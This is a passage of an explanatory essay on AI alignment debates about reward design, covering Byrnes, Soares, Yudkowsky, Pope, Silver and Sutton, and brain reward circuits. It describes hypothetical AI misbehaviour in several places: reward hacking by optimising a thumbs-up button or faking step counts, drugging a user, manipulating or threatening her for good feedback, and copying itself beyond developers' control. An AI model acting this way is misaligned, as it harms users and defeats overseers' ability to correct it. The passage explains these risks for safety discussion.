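Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, illustrated the disagreement with an example in a comment under Byrnes's essay. Suppose that throughout training, users press a thumbs-up button exactly when they are happy. The AI understands both happiness and the button, and it would earn the same reward by caring about either. Marks sees no clear reason to expect it to care about happiness rather than the button. New judgements would help only if they included cases where the two differ. For instance, a user might press the button after reading reassuring medical advice that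 a doctor later marks as wrong.

Byrnes partly agrees with the optimists about today's chatbots. He thinks their behaviour comes mostly from imitating human text, so a chatbot that acts kindly probably isn't hiding complete indifference to people. He makes an exception for models that learn more of their abilities through reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. In 2025 he wrote that he already saw small but increasing amounts of callous behaviour in them.

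The best reason for optimism is probably that a chatbot may be decent mainly because it imitates decent people, but this reason depends very little on the comparison with the brain. If it is right, the reward model only has to preserve that decency, and a frozen one might do so if training against it is brief. Byrnes argues that children imitate people because they want to, whereas a pretrained model imitates text automatically. The way children acquire values is therefore weak evidence about whether this method will keep working, particularly as reinforcement learning plays a larger part.

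Developers can also inspect and edit a network. Byrnes accepts this but says that if a model answers "apple" instead of "banana", it might take decades to find a satisfying explanation. Aircraft engineers can usually explain a plane's odd behaviour much faster. Soares adds that anyone who works out how these networks think will probably learn how to make them more capable before learning how to make them safe. Pope replies that direct optimisation works even if nobody understands the network.

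Repeated experiments may be a more practical advantage. Because the policy stays fixed after training, developers can reset a language model and run the same test thousands of times, which no parent can do with a child. Byrnes wanted Belrose and Pope to say that their essay wouldn't apply if future AI were trained very differently. Belrose refused because the argument requires only some form of white-box optimisation. Conversely, Marblestone's article in Asterisk suggests that Byrnes's model of the brain may be of little use to AI safety if large language models turn out not to need continual learning.

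### Why human kindness might not transfer

In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares disputes the hope that any mind that learns among others will become kind because kindness is useful to it. He thinks kindness spread among our ancestors because it helped them form alliances and have more children. But an AI could win allies without caring about anyone, by building a reputation for honesty or letting others see what it is thinking.

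Many details of human kindness could also have been different, such as how long patience lasts and which kinds of cheating people notice. Some of these details may come from how the brain is built. *Human Values Are Contingent*, from the same online supplement, gives the example of wincing when somebody else drops a rock on their toe. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as a model, which would make it easy for another person's pain to trigger some of their own. An AI's network is very different from a brain, so it might learn to predict human pain without feeling anything like it.

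Soares also worries about what an AI will do when it thinks about its own values. Suppose it is kind to people it can see but not to people far away. It might resolve the inconsistency by caring about everyone, or by deciding that its kindness was a mistake. If this happened after training had ended, a frozen reward model couldn't correct it, while an evaluator that kept learning could do so only if the change showed up in the AI's behavior.

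Raising an AI like a child wouldn't solve this either, according to *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, another page of the supplement. Lessons that work on children depend on how human brains respond to them. Even though its citizens had human brains, the Soviet Union failed to make them perfectly selfless. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes agrees about upbringing, calling it a tempting mistake to think that a loving human family is all an AI needs. A family is an excellent source of correction, but its reactions have their usual effect only if the child cares about them.

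Yudkowsky and Soares think a partial success might not be much better. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that an AI that behaves nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice. A superintelligent AI with a slight wish to preserve humanity might preserve an edited version it liked better, much as people might protect nature but get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children.

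These are good reasons not to assume that AI will become kind just because people do. They are less convincing against methods that start from human text. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, correctly, that an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk. But an AI that always made the choices a kind person would make might be safe even if it felt nothing. The danger is that the imitation will fail in situations unlike those in its training.

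### A reward that adapts to the user

In 2025, David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton proposed an evaluator that would keep learning. In their preprint "Welcome to the Era of Experience", they predict that AI agents will learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Rewards would come from measurements such as heart rate, exam results or profit. A neural network would combine these measurements to suit each user's goal and adjust the combination over time using the user's feedback.

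The preprint doesn't give an exact formula, but Byrnes interprets it as something like

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀₀s₁₀₀,

where each s is a measurement and each w is how much it counts. The agent tries to maximise the reward, while a second learning process adjusts the weights according to whether the user is satisfied. On a podcast, Silver applied the idea to the old example of an AI that covers the world in paperclips. If the paperclips began to upset people, the system would notice and start optimising for something else.

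Byrnes doesn't think this would be safe. Suppose a user asks an AI to improve her fitness, and the reward is her daily steps in thousands plus her hours of sleep. A day with 10,000 steps and eight hours of sleep scores 18. The AI then attaches her step tracker to a paint shaker. The tracker registers 100,000 steps, and the score rises to 108. She complains, and the system updates the reward to stop counting steps. A normal night now scores 8, but the AI can raise the score to 20 by drugging her so that she sleeps for 20 hours, which is worse than faking her steps.

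Byrnes calls the set of possible weights a "100-dimensional snake pit" because he thinks every combination would be dangerous if a powerful AI maximised it. Counting the user's feedback as part of the reward wouldn't solve this, since the AI could threaten or manipulate her into giving good feedback. Hunger is harder to influence in this way, because imagining a meal doesn't make a person less hungry. A capable AI, however, might persuade its user that she is getting fitter when she isn't.

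Goals with shorter time horizons might be safer, because an AI that only has to improve someone's fitness over the next hour has less reason to seize control of anything. But it would also lose the ability to plan long-term, which is one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's proposal. They welcome strategies that people don't understand, while some of Silver's colleagues at DeepMind have studied a method called MONA for preventing such strategies.

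Byrnes gives many examples of bad rewards but doesn't prove that every combination is bad. For a weaker agent, feedback could stop the paint shaker and the drugs before they did much harm, so an adapting reward would be better than a fixed one. His objection is much stronger for an AI that can act before anyone corrects it. If it copies itself onto computers its developers don't control, lowering its reward afterwards may make no difference.

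### Studying what the brain rewards

Byrnes thinks a good solution probably exists and has called for a research field devoted to designing reward functions. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. Neuroscience has a similar gap, because researchers who connect it with AI mostly study how rewards train the brain and pay little attention to the circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that determine what is rewarding.

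Some existing methods, called inverse reinforcement learning, try to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. Byrnes would include these methods in the new field but tentatively doubts that they solve the problems that worry him most. Before an AI that builds its own model of the world can infer a person's goals, it needs some way to tell which part of that model represents a person.

Marblestone also considers reward functions neglected. He suggests comparing the brain's steering circuits in related species that have different social instincts. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has already identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when mice are reunited. But Marblestone thinks that testing Byrnes's theory would require large brain-mapping projects and take more than a few years. He also thinks that even a perfect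 understanding of human drives might not be enough to steer a superintelligence.

Other neuroscientists are interested in more than the brain's rewards. In The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, Patrick Mineault describes a network that correctly recognises his dog as a chihuahua, but identifies it as a microwave after somebody adds carefully chosen noise to the image, too faint for a person to notice. If researchers understood why people aren't fooled, they might be able to build reward models with fewer errors for a policy to exploit. Mineault also wants to learn how people interpret vague instructions. He warns that not everything about humans is safe to copy, and says researchers still know little about how the brain balances competing rewards.

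Mineault and his colleagues have also published a research roadmap, which includes a proposal to infer the brain's reward functions by combining inverse reinforcement learning, comparisons between species, and artificial networks trained on the same tasks as animals (table reproduced in RealKM, 2026). If this worked, developers would have a much better idea of what a fixed reward should contain. They would still have to find out whether that reward had the same effect on an AI, which would have a different body and upbringing, or neither.
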